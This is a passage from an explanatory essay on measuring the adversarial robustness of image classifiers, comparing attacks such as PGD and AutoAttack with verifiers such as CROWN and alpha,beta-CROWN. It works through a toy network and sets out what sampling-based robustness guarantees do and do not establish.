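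They tested 49 published networks. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The table shows six examples, at radius 0.3 for MNIST and about 0.031 for CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy against robustness, and Blohm and colleagues use it for half of their networks.

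| Network | Original paper | Improved PGD, cross-entropy | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 88.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, MNIST | 95.6% | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 network with vanishing gradients | 43.2% | 79.7% | 40.2% |
| Largest failure of the cross-entropy attack, CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% |

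The gap between the last two columns is a lower bound on the cross-entropy attack's miss rate on the test images. It is between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points for the first four networks, but 39 and 89 points for the last two. The same attack can therefore be fairly reliable on one network and almost useless on another. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, was the strongest single attack on all nine MNIST networks in the study, so it found adversarial examples that PGD missed.

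The TRADES rows may also make PGD look more reliable than it is. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that, with identical settings, some training runs but not others produce networks that look far more robust under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack. Square Attack accounted for most of the difference, which points to gradient masking. A good result for PGD on one TRADES network therefore doesn't show that PGD will work on another.

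Recent evaluations also show small differences and occasional failures. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 and left out FAB, which raised the measured accuracy by only about half a percentage point. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with a gradient-free attack on many classifiers, mostly kernel methods, and found gradient masking in only one type. But *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, describes gradient masking as an unresolved problem, with no single procedure that handles every kind of system. It gives the example of defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it, for which standard tools can compute the wrong gradients.

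*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. AutoAttack is not the strongest possible attack on every network, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the ranking also gives a "best known accuracy", which can come from other attacks. A reliable attack does not have to be an ensemble like AutoAttack. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a single attack with a better objective matches AutoAttack's estimates on CIFAR-10 without restarts.

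### When every attack fails

Comparing attacks reveals that one missed an adversarial example only if another succeeds. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built networks with adversarial examples that every attack they tried missed. They chose a point near the edge of an input's ball and trained the network to misclassify it, while using adversarial training to make the network robust almost everywhere else. They then discarded every planted example that AutoAttack or PGD could find, running PGD from 1,000 random starts for 5,000 steps each.

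All of these attacks missed 206 adversarial examples that are known to exist, spread over 26 small networks. Blohm and colleagues' MNIST check takes at most 200 steps, one 25,000th of that PGD budget. Ladner and colleagues still include the benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, where it now also covers a residual network.

The planted examples are hard to find because they lie very close to the decision boundary. In one network with 25 inputs and a radius of 0.5, their average distance to the boundary was 0.00026. A cube extending that far in each direction fills about 10^(−82) of the ball. The misclassified region may be larger than the cube, but if it is close to that small, random starts will almost never land in it. Gradients outside the region don't help either, because adversarial training has shaped them to point away from it or in no particular direction.

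These networks are counterexamples to the general claim that a sufficiently long PGD search is as good as a proof. In the toy network, each extra start cuts the chance of a miss by a factor of four, but in these networks 1,000 starts per input were not enough. Because the networks are artificial, they don't show how common such hidden examples are in ordinary ones.

An adversarial example at distance d disproves robustness at radius d and every larger radius, however crude the attack was. If PGD finds nothing, every positive value of r* remains possible, including values far below the distance it searched. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) therefore treat the share of inputs that survive an attack as an upper bound on the share that are robust. They add that an attack can even rank two networks wrongly, because the result depends on the attack and some networks were trained against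 that same attack.

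## What does linear bound propagation establish about one input?

Linear bound propagation computes a lower bound on the margin that holds everywhere in the ball, whereas an attack tests individual points. If the bound is positive, the computation proves that no point in the ball changes the class. If it is negative, the input may still be robust, because the bound is usually lower than the true minimum.

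Xu, Shi and colleagues call this approach linear relaxation based perturbation analysis (LiRPA) in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020). It finds two linear functions of the input that bound the network's output from below and above throughout the ball. Minimising a linear function over the ball takes one line of arithmetic, whereas minimising the network itself is hard. LiRPA methods differ mainly in how closely their linear functions follow the network.

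### Interval bounds

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, keeps only a range for each unit. It starts with the range of every input coordinate and works forward layer by layer. To find the upper end of a weighted sum, it uses the upper ends of the values with positive weights and the lower ends of those with negative weights. ReLU then replaces any negative end with zero.

In the toy network, with a ball of radius ρ around the centre, x1 and x2 both lie between −ρ and ρ. Their sum and their difference then both lie between −2ρ and 2ρ, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 2ρ after the ReLU. The margin is 1 minus both units, which gives

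m ≥ 1 − 2ρ − 2ρ = 1 − 4ρ.

This is positive for every ρ below 1/4, so intervals certify half of the true radius of 1/2.

The other half is lost because the two units cannot both reach 2ρ at the same input. The first reaches it only at (ρ, ρ) and the second only at (ρ, −ρ). Once we reduce each unit to a range, we no longer know which inputs produced its extremes, so we must assume the worst cases coincide. This loss recurs in every layer of a deep network, and Xu and colleagues warn that the resulting bounds can be very loose.

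### CROWN

CROWN, one of the standard LiRPA methods, avoids part of this loss by keeping the bound as a formula in the input coordinates until the last step. For a ReLU network, it works like this:

1. Find a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the number that enters each ReLU, called its pre-activation.
2. Enclose each ReLU between two lines that are valid from l to u.
3. Start from the margin and work backwards through the layers, replacing each ReLU with one of its lines, until only input coordinates remain.
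4. Minimise the resulting linear function over the ball.

Step 2 loses nothing if the pre-activation cannot change sign. If l is at least zero, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged, and if u is at most zero, it always returns zero. Such a ReLU is called stable, and a single straight line describes it exactly. An unstable ReLU, with l below zero and u above it, has a kink inside its range. The lowest possible line above it joins its values at the two ends:

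ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Below it, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid.

In step 3, the sign of the ReLU's coefficient determines which line to use. We want a lower bound on the margin, so a ReLU that adds to the margin gets its lower line and a ReLU that subtracts from it gets its upper line. In the toy network, both ReLUs subtract. Their pre-activations run from −2ρ to 2ρ, which makes the upper line z/2 + ρ, and substituting x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 for z gives

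m ≥ 1 − ((x1 + x2)/2 + ρ) − ((x1 − x2)/2 + ρ) = 1 − 2ρ − x1.

The two x2 terms cancel, which was impossible with intervals. The bound is lowest at x1 = ρ, where it equals 1 − 3ρ. CROWN therefore certifies every radius below 1/3.

The smallest value of a linear function over an L∞ ball of radius ρ is its value at the centre minus ρ times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, because each coordinate can move by the full ρ in whichever direction lowers the function.

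The gap that remains between 1/3 and 1/2 comes from the upper lines. At the point (ρ, ρ), the second ReLU receives 0 and returns 0, but its upper line allows it to return ρ. The wider the range of an unstable ReLU, the further its upper line rises above the kink. CROWN should therefore do better at inputs where the ReLUs are far from switching, as three inputs on the horizontal axis show:

| Input | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN | True radius |
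|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.15 | 0.233 | 0.3 |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At (0.4, 0), both ReLUs stay active throughout the ball of radius 0.1, so the network is linear there and CROWN is exact. Interval propagation still certifies only half the radius, because it ignores the dependence between neurons that share inputs, even when no ReLU is unstable.

### Deeper networks and auto_LiRPA

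The toy network has one hidden layer, so plain arithmetic gives the pre-activation bounds. In a deeper network, each layer's bounds depend on the lines chosen in earlier layers. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. For each layer in turn, the verifier substitutes backwards to the input, minimises and maximises over the region to get ranges, and uses those ranges to draw the lines for the next ReLUs. It repeats this until it reaches the margins. Wide ranges in an early layer produce poor lines, which widen the ranges of later layers, so looseness accumulates.

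With ten classes, the verifier bounds nine margins, one for each rival class. Each margin is a difference between two logits, and the verifier bounds this difference directly because bounding the logits separately would give a looser bound.

Only the last step, minimizing the linear function, depends on the shape of the region. Deng and colleagues study attacks that can change a few pixels by any amount. To find the minimum for these attacks, we change only the few pixels that can lower the function the most, while for the L∞ ball we change every pixel.

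Before 2020, researchers had to derive these substitutions by hand for each kind of architecture. Xu and colleagues automated them in the auto_LiRPA library. The library treats a network as a graph of operations and applies a bounding rule to each one, much as machine-learning software computes gradients. It can work backwards from the output, as above, or carry linear functions of the input forwards from the first layer. On the toy network, both directions give 1 − 3ρ. Xu and colleagues prove that the backward bounds hold for every input in the region, whatever the graph. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors can still cause wrong verdicts, as can software bugs.

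### Why a failed proof is not a counterexample

At the centre of the toy network, CROWN's lower bound on the margin for a radius of 0.4 is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. CROWN therefore cannot certify the input, although the true margin never falls below 0.2 in that ball. At a radius of 0.6, the bound is −0.8, and the ball does contain adversarial examples. A negative bound does not establish whether adversarial examples exist, so Deng and colleagues label such a region "unknown" rather than unsafe.

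When a proof fails, we can look for a counterexample by running the network on the point where the linear bound is lowest. At radius 0.6, that point could be (0.6, 0), where the true margin is −0.2, so it is an adversarial example. At radius 0.4, it could be (0.4, 0), where the true margin is 0.2, which shows only that this point is safe. At radii between 1/3 and 1/2, no counterexample exists, but plain CROWN cannot prove robustness.

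We can then either look for better linear functions over the same ball or divide the problem into smaller ones on which the functions fit more closely.

### α-CROWN

An unstable ReLU's input range fixes its upper line, but its lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. CROWN normally chooses each slope with a simple rule, for example 1 if the range extends further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise. α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable parameters α and improves them by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time without invalidating the proof.

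α-CROWN gives no improvement at the centre of the toy network, where it also reaches only 1/3. Both ReLUs subtract from the margin, so the bound uses only their upper lines.

The slopes do matter at inputs that the network puts in the second class. Take the point (1, 0.8), where the margin m is −1. The second class now has to stay ahead, so we need a lower bound on

−m = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 1.

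Both ReLUs now add to the quantity we are bounding. The first is active throughout any ball of radius up to 0.9, but the second becomes unstable once the radius exceeds 0.1. If the second ReLU's lower line has slope 0, that line is zero and the bound is x1 + x2 − 1, which is at least 0.8 − 2ρ, so the certified radius is 0.4. With slope 1, the bound is 2·x1 − 1, which is at least 1 − 2ρ, so the certified radius is 0.5, the true radius.

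The simple rule gives slope 1 here. In a deep network it can easily give a poor slope, because it depends only on the range of one ReLU and not on how later layers use the result. The α,β-CROWN team also optimises the slopes for the bounds of intermediate layers, according to its description reproduced by Ladner and colleagues. This can narrow the ranges and thus lower the upper lines. Each gradient step recomputes the bounds, so α-CROWN takes longer than CROWN. It is still an incomplete check, and can fail to verify a robust input however long it runs.

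### Branch and bound

To certify the remaining radii at the centre, we can split a ReLU into its active and inactive cases. In each case the ReLU is exactly linear, so its upper line no longer overstates it. Branch and bound repeats this until it has a proof for every case or finds a counterexample. For a radius of 0.4, the search goes like this:

1. With no splits, the bound is −0.2, so we split the first ReLU.
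2. If the first ReLU is inactive, only the second subtracts from the margin. The bound rises to 0.2, which proves this case.
3. If the first ReLU is active, the bound is still −0.2, because the upper line of the second ReLU can still overstate its output by up to 0.4. We split the second ReLU.
4. If both are active, the margin is exactly 1 − 2·x1, which is at least 0.2.
5. If only the first is active, the margin is 1 − x1 − x2, which is also at least 0.2.

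Three cases cover the whole ball, and all are proved. The same three cases work for every radius below 1/2, so the search recovers the true radius. The case where the first ReLU was inactive did not require splitting the second. A network with k unstable ReLUs has up to 2^k cases, so whether the method is practical depends on avoiding such splits.

A verifier can also split the ball itself. Splitting the toy network's ball in half at x2 = 0 narrows the ranges of both ReLUs and raises the radius that CROWN certifies from 1/3 to 3/8. Further splits raise it more. This works well for networks with a few inputs, but an image has hundreds or thousands of coordinates to split.

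Given enough time, branch and bound turns an incomplete check into a complete one. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear there, and linear programming can settle the case exactly. A search that reaches its time limit with one case open has not proved robustness over the whole ball, even if it has proved every other case.

### β-CROWN and cutting planes

Assuming that a ReLU is inactive restricts us to the part of the ball where its pre-activation is at most zero. Plain CROWN replaces the ReLU with zero but still minimises over the whole ball, including points where the pre-activation is positive. β-CROWN accounts for this restriction when computing the bound.

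The point (1, 0.8) with radius 0.45 shows the difference. A verifier that uses slope 0 gets a bound of −0.1, so suppose it splits the second ReLU. In the inactive case, the bound is x1 + x2 − 1, which is still −0.1 at the corner (0.55, 0.35). But x1 − x2 is 0.2 at that corner, so the corner belongs to the active case.

Within the inactive case, x1 − x2 is never positive, so we can add β(x1 − x2) to the bound for any β ≥ 0 and it remains a valid lower bound for that case. With β = 1, the bound becomes 2·x1 − 1, which is at least 0.1 over the whole ball and proves the case. β-CROWN chooses these multipliers by gradient ascent, as it does the slopes, so it can use the restrictions without a separate linear programming solver.

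The restriction can also shrink the region. In the same case, x1 is at least 0.55 and x2 is at least x1, so the lower bound on x2 rises from 0.35 to 0.55. Minimising x1 + x2 − 1 over the smaller box again gives 0.1. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues added this kind of clipping to α,β-CROWN in *Clip-and-Verify*. According to the tool's team, clipping can more than halve the time needed to verify that a neural controller keeps a system stable.

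Cutting planes address a different weakness, that the lines treat every ReLU separately. In the ball around the toy network's centre, the upper lines allow the two hidden units to have a sum as large as 3ρ, although their true sum never exceeds 2ρ. Adding the constraint "the sum is at most 2ρ" excludes these impossible combinations and raises the bound to 1 − 2ρ without splitting, which certifies every radius below 1/2. Finding useful constraints is much harder in a large network, where nobody can read them off a formula.

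α,β-CROWN combines all of these methods with an attack that searches for counterexamples. It runs bound propagation on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to a mixed integer programming solver, which decides the on/off state of each ReLU exactly. An extension called GenBaB splits other nonlinear functions, so the search also works on networks that do not use ReLU. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the organisers conclude that the best tools seem to be converging on this combination of linear bounds, graphics processors and branch and bound.

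### From a proof to a radius

Like standard PGD, a verifier tests one radius at a time, so Blohm and colleagues use binary search to find a radius for each input. The search moves to a larger radius if the verifier certifies the current one and to a smaller radius if it does not.

For the centre of the toy network, with CROWN as the verifier and 0.5 as the largest radius considered, four queries give:

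| Radius tried | CROWN's bound on the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | certified |
| 0.375 | −0.125 | not certified |
| 0.3125 | 0.0625 | certified |
| 0.34375 | −0.031 | not certified |

The search returns 0.3125, the largest radius it certified. More queries would bring this value closer to 1/3 but never beyond it. The search must return the certified end of the final interval, not its midpoint, because nothing has been proved about the midpoint.

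The reported radius is a valid lower bound because every certified ball is free of adversarial examples, even if the search misses a larger radius that the verifier could have certified. The search can miss one because linear bounds do not always get steadily worse as the ball grows. A slightly larger ball can change which lower line the simple rule selects, and the new line may give better bounds.

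If the verifier certifies none of the radii tried, the search returns zero. Zero is a valid lower bound for any input, so we can't infer from it whether the input is fragile. The same applies to a complete verifier that runs out of time.

Blohm and colleagues use the bounds from auto_LiRPA and describe no branch and bound, so their LiRPA check is the fast, incomplete one. They acknowledge that it may report radii that are too small. α,β-CROWN uses the same library inside a complete search, so its competition record does not show how tight their radii are. They do not name the bounding method, although on the toy network, switching from intervals to CROWN is enough to increase the radius at the centre from 1/4 to 1/3.

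For each input, auto_LiRPA computes an upper bound on every class's logit minus the predicted class's logit. One of these differences is the predicted class's logit minus itself, which is always zero. The input counts as robust if the largest bound is zero, which means that no other class's logit can exceed the predicted class's.

They also built a check from Marabou, a complete verifier, but left it out of the repeated experiments because it took too much computation. The binary search with Marabou covers radii up to 0.5 with four bits of precision, which gives steps of about 0.03. If a complete verifier settles every query, the true radius lies within one step of the reported one. With auto_LiRPA, the true radius can be any distance above the reported one, and loose bounds usually contribute more to that gap than the step size does.

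### Which networks can current tools handle?

The 2026 competition benchmarks give an idea of what the complete search can attempt. The organisers generally limit each benchmark to six hours in total for all queries, and most tools ran on a machine with a single 24 GB graphics processor. The time limits below are averages calculated from the budgets and query counts that Ladner and colleagues list.

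| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
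| Tiny ImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes |

These limits are far shorter than some early verification times. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks, queries took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

A benchmark can appear in the table even if tools cannot solve most of its queries. In the clearest case, VGG16, some queries change a single pixel and others change all 150,528 input values, so its inclusion does not show that anyone can prove ordinary L∞ robustness for a network with 138 million parameters. The lattice networks are also easier to verify than their size suggests, because they have only two inputs and a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces and bound each one.

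For image classifiers, the residual networks with a few million parameters are a better guide to the current scale. Their queries are harder than average because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, removed the images that plain CROWN could already verify, though the team also made the networks easier to verify by using CROWN during training. The vision transformers have about a fiftieth of the parameters and the same time limit. To make them verifiable, the team reduced them to two or three layers and replaced one of their standard operations with a simpler one. The team also tests them only at a radius of 1/255, or one brightness level per pixel.

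In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 queries in the main track, more than any other tool. Kaulen and colleagues count 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples among them. NeuralSAT came second, with 2,437. In 2026, vibecheck came second. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it uses many of the same techniques, including optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

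The 2026 competition also included a tool, SuperSimple, that is close to the fast check on its own. It runs PGD to look for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN through auto_LiRPA, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It has no branch and bound and ran without a graphics processor, yet it came ninth out of thirteen, ahead of the complete verifier nnenum. The comparison with nnenum somewhat overstates SuperSimple's strength, because scores add up over benchmarks and nnenum entered only about half of them. Still, linear bounds are evidently enough for a useful share of the queries, even without branch and bound.

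### Why training matters more than size

The cost of a search depends mostly on how many ReLUs are unstable within the ball and how wide their ranges are. Extra parameters add to the cost of computing each bound, but a stable ReLU needs no splitting, however large the network around it. A competition benchmark called Relusplitter demonstrates this by rewriting networks so that they compute exactly the same function but are harder to verify. For example, suppose a pre-activation z always lies between 3 and 5. Its ReLU is stable and returns z. We can replace it with

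4 + ReLU(z − 4) − ReLU(4 − z),

which also equals z but contains two unstable ReLUs. The predictions and true radii stay the same, while the bounds get looser and the search gets longer.

Certified training computes guaranteed bounds during training and penalises the network when they are poor. This works because the bounds have gradients with respect to the weights. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, explain that the resulting networks are easier to verify, and that the best current methods use interval bounds, the loosest kind. Loose bounds are less of a problem if the network learns weights for which they are good enough.

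Adversarial training does not have the same effect, because it does not directly tighten the bounds. A network can therefore resist every known attack and still be very difficult to certify.

One competition benchmark was designed to test the effect of training. For each dataset, it includes three networks with the same architecture, which has seven hidden layers of 250 units. One network was trained normally, one with interval bounds, and one with a related set-based method. The time limit is short, so the results show which networks a verifier can handle quickly.

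Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos report that networks produced by certified training generally classify unchanged inputs far less accurately than normally trained ones, and that adjusting the training trades this accuracy against certified accuracy. Some queries also remain hard after certified training. A 2026 benchmark named "challenging certified training" allows an average of six minutes per query. When comparing training methods, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos used a less demanding incomplete check to choose which candidate networks to keep, because a complete search for every candidate would have taken too much computation.

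Blohm and colleagues use normal training and TRADES, neither of which is designed to make verification easier. They ran the LiRPA check on two digit classifiers, with 39,000 and about 1.7 million parameters. The competition handles image networks of similar size or larger, but it allows a complete search and often uses networks trained for verification. Its results are therefore likely to be more favourable than those from auto_LiRPA's bounds alone on these two classifiers.

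## What does the global guarantee mean with each check?

PGD's radius is an upper bound on the true radius r*, because it is the distance to a real adversarial example, and LiRPA's is a lower bound, because it comes from a proof. For every input, therefore,

LiRPA radius ≤ r* ≤ PGD radius.

If PGD finds no adversarial example, we count its radius as infinite, and the order still holds. The left-hand inequality holds only if the verifier is sound.

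Now choose a radius ρ and look at the inputs that fall short of it. If PGD reports less than ρ, the true radius is also below ρ. If the true radius is below ρ, LiRPA cannot certify ρ. This remains true when we consider only inputs with confidence at least κ, so

Let r* be an input's true robustness radius, the distance to its nearest adversarial example. PGD can miss adversarial examples, so the radius it reports is at least r*, while the radius LiRPA certifies is at most r*. It follows that Pr(PGD radius < ρ | confidence ≥ κ) ≤ Pr(r* < ρ | confidence ≥ κ) ≤ Pr(LiRPA radius < ρ | confidence ≥ κ). An upper bound on the LiRPA probability is therefore also an upper bound on the probability that a confidently classified input has a true radius below ρ, but an upper bound on the PGD probability only limits how often PGD finds an adversarial example within ρ.

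The probability in the middle is the one users care about, and I will call it the true failure rate.

The sampling theorem bounds the probability that a check returns a value below ρ. With LiRPA, this is the largest of the three probabilities, so the bound also holds for the true failure rate. In Blohm and colleagues' LiRPA setting, fewer than 5% of confident predictions have an adversarial example within ρ, whatever attack is used to search for it.

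With PGD, the theorem limits the smallest of the three but not the other two. As an extreme case, suppose every input to the toy network is the centre (0,0) and PGD always starts there, where the zero gradient keeps it from moving. The theorem then correctly gives a bound of 1% on PGD's successes at radius 0.6, although every input has an adversarial example at a distance just over 0.5.

With PGD as the check, the guarantee means that if we draw a new input with confidence at least κ and run the same attack, with the same loss, step size and step limit, the chance that it finds an adversarial example closer than ρ is below 1%. Blohm and colleagues therefore define robustness "according to" a given check. They test their guarantees by running that check again on held-out images. This fairly tests the claim about the attack, but it cannot reveal adversarial examples that PGD misses in both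 sets of images.

The same distinction applies to radii looked up in the robustness map. With LiRPA, |M|ε bounds the chance that a new input's true radius is smaller than the map's value, whereas with PGD it bounds only the chance that PGD would report a smaller radius.

### Adding the miss rate

PGD either finds an adversarial example within ρ of a fragile input or misses it. The true failure rate is therefore the sum of two parts:

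Pr(r* < ρ | confidence ≥ κ) = Pr(PGD radius < ρ | confidence ≥ κ) + μ < ε/p_min + μ.

Here μ is the miss rate among inputs with confidence at least κ. Suppose the sample gives a PGD bound of 1% and μ is 2%. The true failure rate is then at least 2% and below 3%, so treating the 1% as a limit on fragile inputs would understate their rate by a factor of two or more. In this example, the attack misses at least two thirds of the fragile inputs.

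A larger sample reduces only the PGD bound. Reducing that bound from 1% to 0.1% requires about 11.3 million inputs instead of 989,534. This lowers the total from 3% to 2.1%, but no sample size can bring the total below 2%.

Both terms must refer to the same confidence level. If only 1% of inputs reach confidence κ, a miss rate of 0.02% over all inputs could mean a miss rate as high as 2% among the confident ones, since all the misses could be among them. This is a realistic worry with the cross-entropy loss because its gradients shrink as confidence rises.

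They must also refer to the same radius. An input with a true radius of 0.03 and a PGD radius of 0.09 counts as a miss for any ρ above 0.03 and up to 0.09. At ρ = 0.1, PGD correctly identifies it as fragile. A user who measures μ at 0.1 therefore cannot use the result at 0.05. Since the robustness map's radii are set after sampling, the user needs an upper bound on μ that holds at whichever radius the map returns.

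There is good evidence that μ is often above zero. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares PGD with an exact verifier on a range of MNIST networks trained to be robust. For every network, the verifier found adversarial examples for all the test images that PGD broke and for some that PGD did not. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives a single example from a small convolutional network, where an image of an eight appeared robust at radius 0.1 after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, but was not. Neither result gives μ for another network. Putting an upper limit on μ requires a check stronger than the attack, such as a complete verifier run on a random subset of the inputs.

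### What one loose proof can do

LiRPA has the opposite problem, because it fails on robust inputs that it cannot certify as well as on all the fragile ones. Maleki and colleagues (2026) call these uncertified robust inputs false negatives in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. They note that nobody can count them directly, since an incomplete verifier returns the same result for them as for fragile inputs. Suppose 0.2% of confident inputs are fragile at ρ and LiRPA fails to certify another 10%. The theorem then has to bound a failure rate of 10.2%, so it cannot give a 5% guarantee at that radius, even though the share of fragile inputs is far below 5%. The user has to accept a smaller radius at which nearly every proof succeeds.

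The robustness map makes this worse because one input with a low radius limits its value at every confidence level up to that input's confidence. If LiRPA returns zero for a single very confident input, nearly the whole map is zero, even if it certifies 0.04 for every other input. The guarantee is still true where the map is zero, but it is trivial because no radius is below zero.

Typical looseness is already considerable. On untrained networks, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) found certified radii two to three times smaller than the radii from PGD. Solving the linear relaxation more precisely hardly narrowed the gap. These are averages over ten images per dataset, whereas the map depends on the worst of 31,635 proofs. (Part of the gap may also be due to PGD, since the true radius can lie anywhere between the two.)

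A user who needs only one confidence threshold can avoid depending on a single proof. The smallest certified radius among 459 confident inputs gives a 1% bound with 99% certainty. The second smallest among 662 confident inputs gives the same bound, because the chance of drawing at most one input from a region of probability 1% is then just under 1%. One useless proof then no longer makes the bound useless. This works only if useless proofs are rare. If LiRPA fails on 10% of confident inputs, no choice of rank will produce a 1% bound.

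### The true map lies between the two

If we run both checks on the same sample, we get two maps. Taking a minimum preserves the order of the radii, so at every confidence level the LiRPA map lies at or below the map that a perfect check would produce, and the PGD map lies at or above it. Five invented inputs show how far apart they can be:

| Confidence | LiRPA radius | True radius | PGD radius | LiRPA map | True map | PGD map |
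|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.004 | 0.030 | 0.062 |
| 0.95 | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.062 |
| 0.98 | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.071 | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.071 |

The loose proof at confidence 0.95 keeps the LiRPA map at 0.004 in four of the five rows. PGD's one bad miss, at confidence 0.90, more than doubles the map's value in that row. The same miss has no effect at confidence 0.60, because a different input sets the minimum there and PGD measured it well. So PGD can overestimate many radii without changing the map much if it is accurate on the most fragile inputs, but we don't know whether it is.

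The PGD map also puts an upper limit on how much a better verifier could gain. At any radius above the one it gives, the sample already contains a real adversarial example, so no sound check could give a guarantee at that radius from this sample. At confidence 0.90, a better verifier could raise the certified radius from 0.004 to at most 0.062. The radius it could actually reach is 0.030, but we would need that verifier to find this out.

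The two maps are guaranteed to bracket the truth only if they come from the same inputs. Blohm and colleagues use about 31 times as many inputs for PGD as for LiRPA, and a minimum over more inputs tends to be smaller. A PGD map from the larger sample could therefore lie below a LiRPA map from the smaller one, so their published maps may not bracket the truth.

Robust accuracy is bounded from below and above in the same way. In one example from Maleki and colleagues, a fast verifier certifies 14% of MNIST inputs, while the upper bound on robust accuracy is 48%. Mu and Lim observe that such gaps are often large and that few models improve both bounds at once.

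For a single input and a single radius ρ, the two checks can produce four combinations of results:

| Attack | Proof | What follows for this input | What follows for the global guarantee at ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds an example | fails | not robust at ρ | counterexample with either check |
| finds nothing | succeeds | robust at ρ | no counterexample with either check |
| finds nothing | fails | undecided | passes with PGD, counterexample with LiRPA |
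| finds an example | succeeds | impossible with a sound verifier | none until somebody has found the error |

The two guarantees differ only because of the undecided inputs, which PGD counts as robust and LiRPA counts as fragile. If a sample contains none at ρ, the checks agree on every input in it, and the PGD results support the same guarantee as the proofs.

### Attacks with random starts

PGD with random starts can give different radii for the same input, because the radius also depends on the random seed. The theorem still applies if every run uses an independent seed. We treat each input and its seed as a single random draw, which gives one confidence and one radius, and so one point in the plane. The proof therefore holds unchanged. The guarantee then covers a new input attacked with a new seed.

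The check must not carry anything over from one input to the next. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, call such a procedure "stateless" and require the same of the randomised networks they test. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which uses sampling to verify deep learning compilers, also assumes independent draws and a stateless check. An attack would violate this condition if it started from whichever perturbation fooled the network on the previous image, or if it adjusted its step size while working through the sample. The step size can be tuned beforehand on separate data. The attack can also use the same starting offset for every input, but then the guarantee covers only attacks that start from that offset.

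When the attack uses random seeds, its miss rate is an average over seeds as well as inputs. If 1% of confident inputs behave like the centre of the toy network, where a run fails with probability 1/4, a single run per input finds adversarial examples for 0.75% of confident inputs and misses them for 0.25%. With three starts per input, the missed share falls to about 0.016%.

Averaging over seeds can also hide a serious weakness. If every confident input is fragile but each run has only a 0.9% chance of finding an adversarial example, a 1% guarantee for one run is correct. But an attacker who tries 100 independent runs on the same input will succeed about 60% of the time. To cover that attacker, the check has to make 100 runs on each sampled input and report the smallest radius.

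### When a bound on one attack is enough

In the thesis, Blohm defends the use of attacks because exhaustive verification is infeasible for large networks and because, in some applications, the user has a particular attacker in mind, such as one who can see only the network's output and its gradient. Blohm argues that the examples an attack misses do not then invalidate the guarantee, since it concerns robustness against that kind of attack.

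This is a reasonable position, but "that kind of attack" is too broad, because the theorem covers one attack with one set of settings. Another attacker with the same access could choose a different loss or more starts, and Croce and Hein's results show that such choices can reveal that an apparently robust network has no robustness at all. Blohm and colleagues' check also isn't quite what an attacker would run. It takes tiny steps from the original input to measure a distance, whereas an attacker who only needs the class to change somewhere within ρ can start anywhere in the ball and take larger steps.

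Baluta and colleagues make the related objection that attacks keep improving, so evaluations based on them are specific to one attack and a "moving target". A PGD guarantee remains mathematically correct after somebody publishes a stronger attack, but it doesn't cover that attack.

I find the empirical reading most convincing when nobody is choosing the attack adaptively, for instance when a developer checks whether a new version of a network is easier to break with a standard attack.

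ProCerDCL similarly states that a positive verdict in its own results applies to one distribution and one check, allows rare violations and does not imply worst-case robustness.

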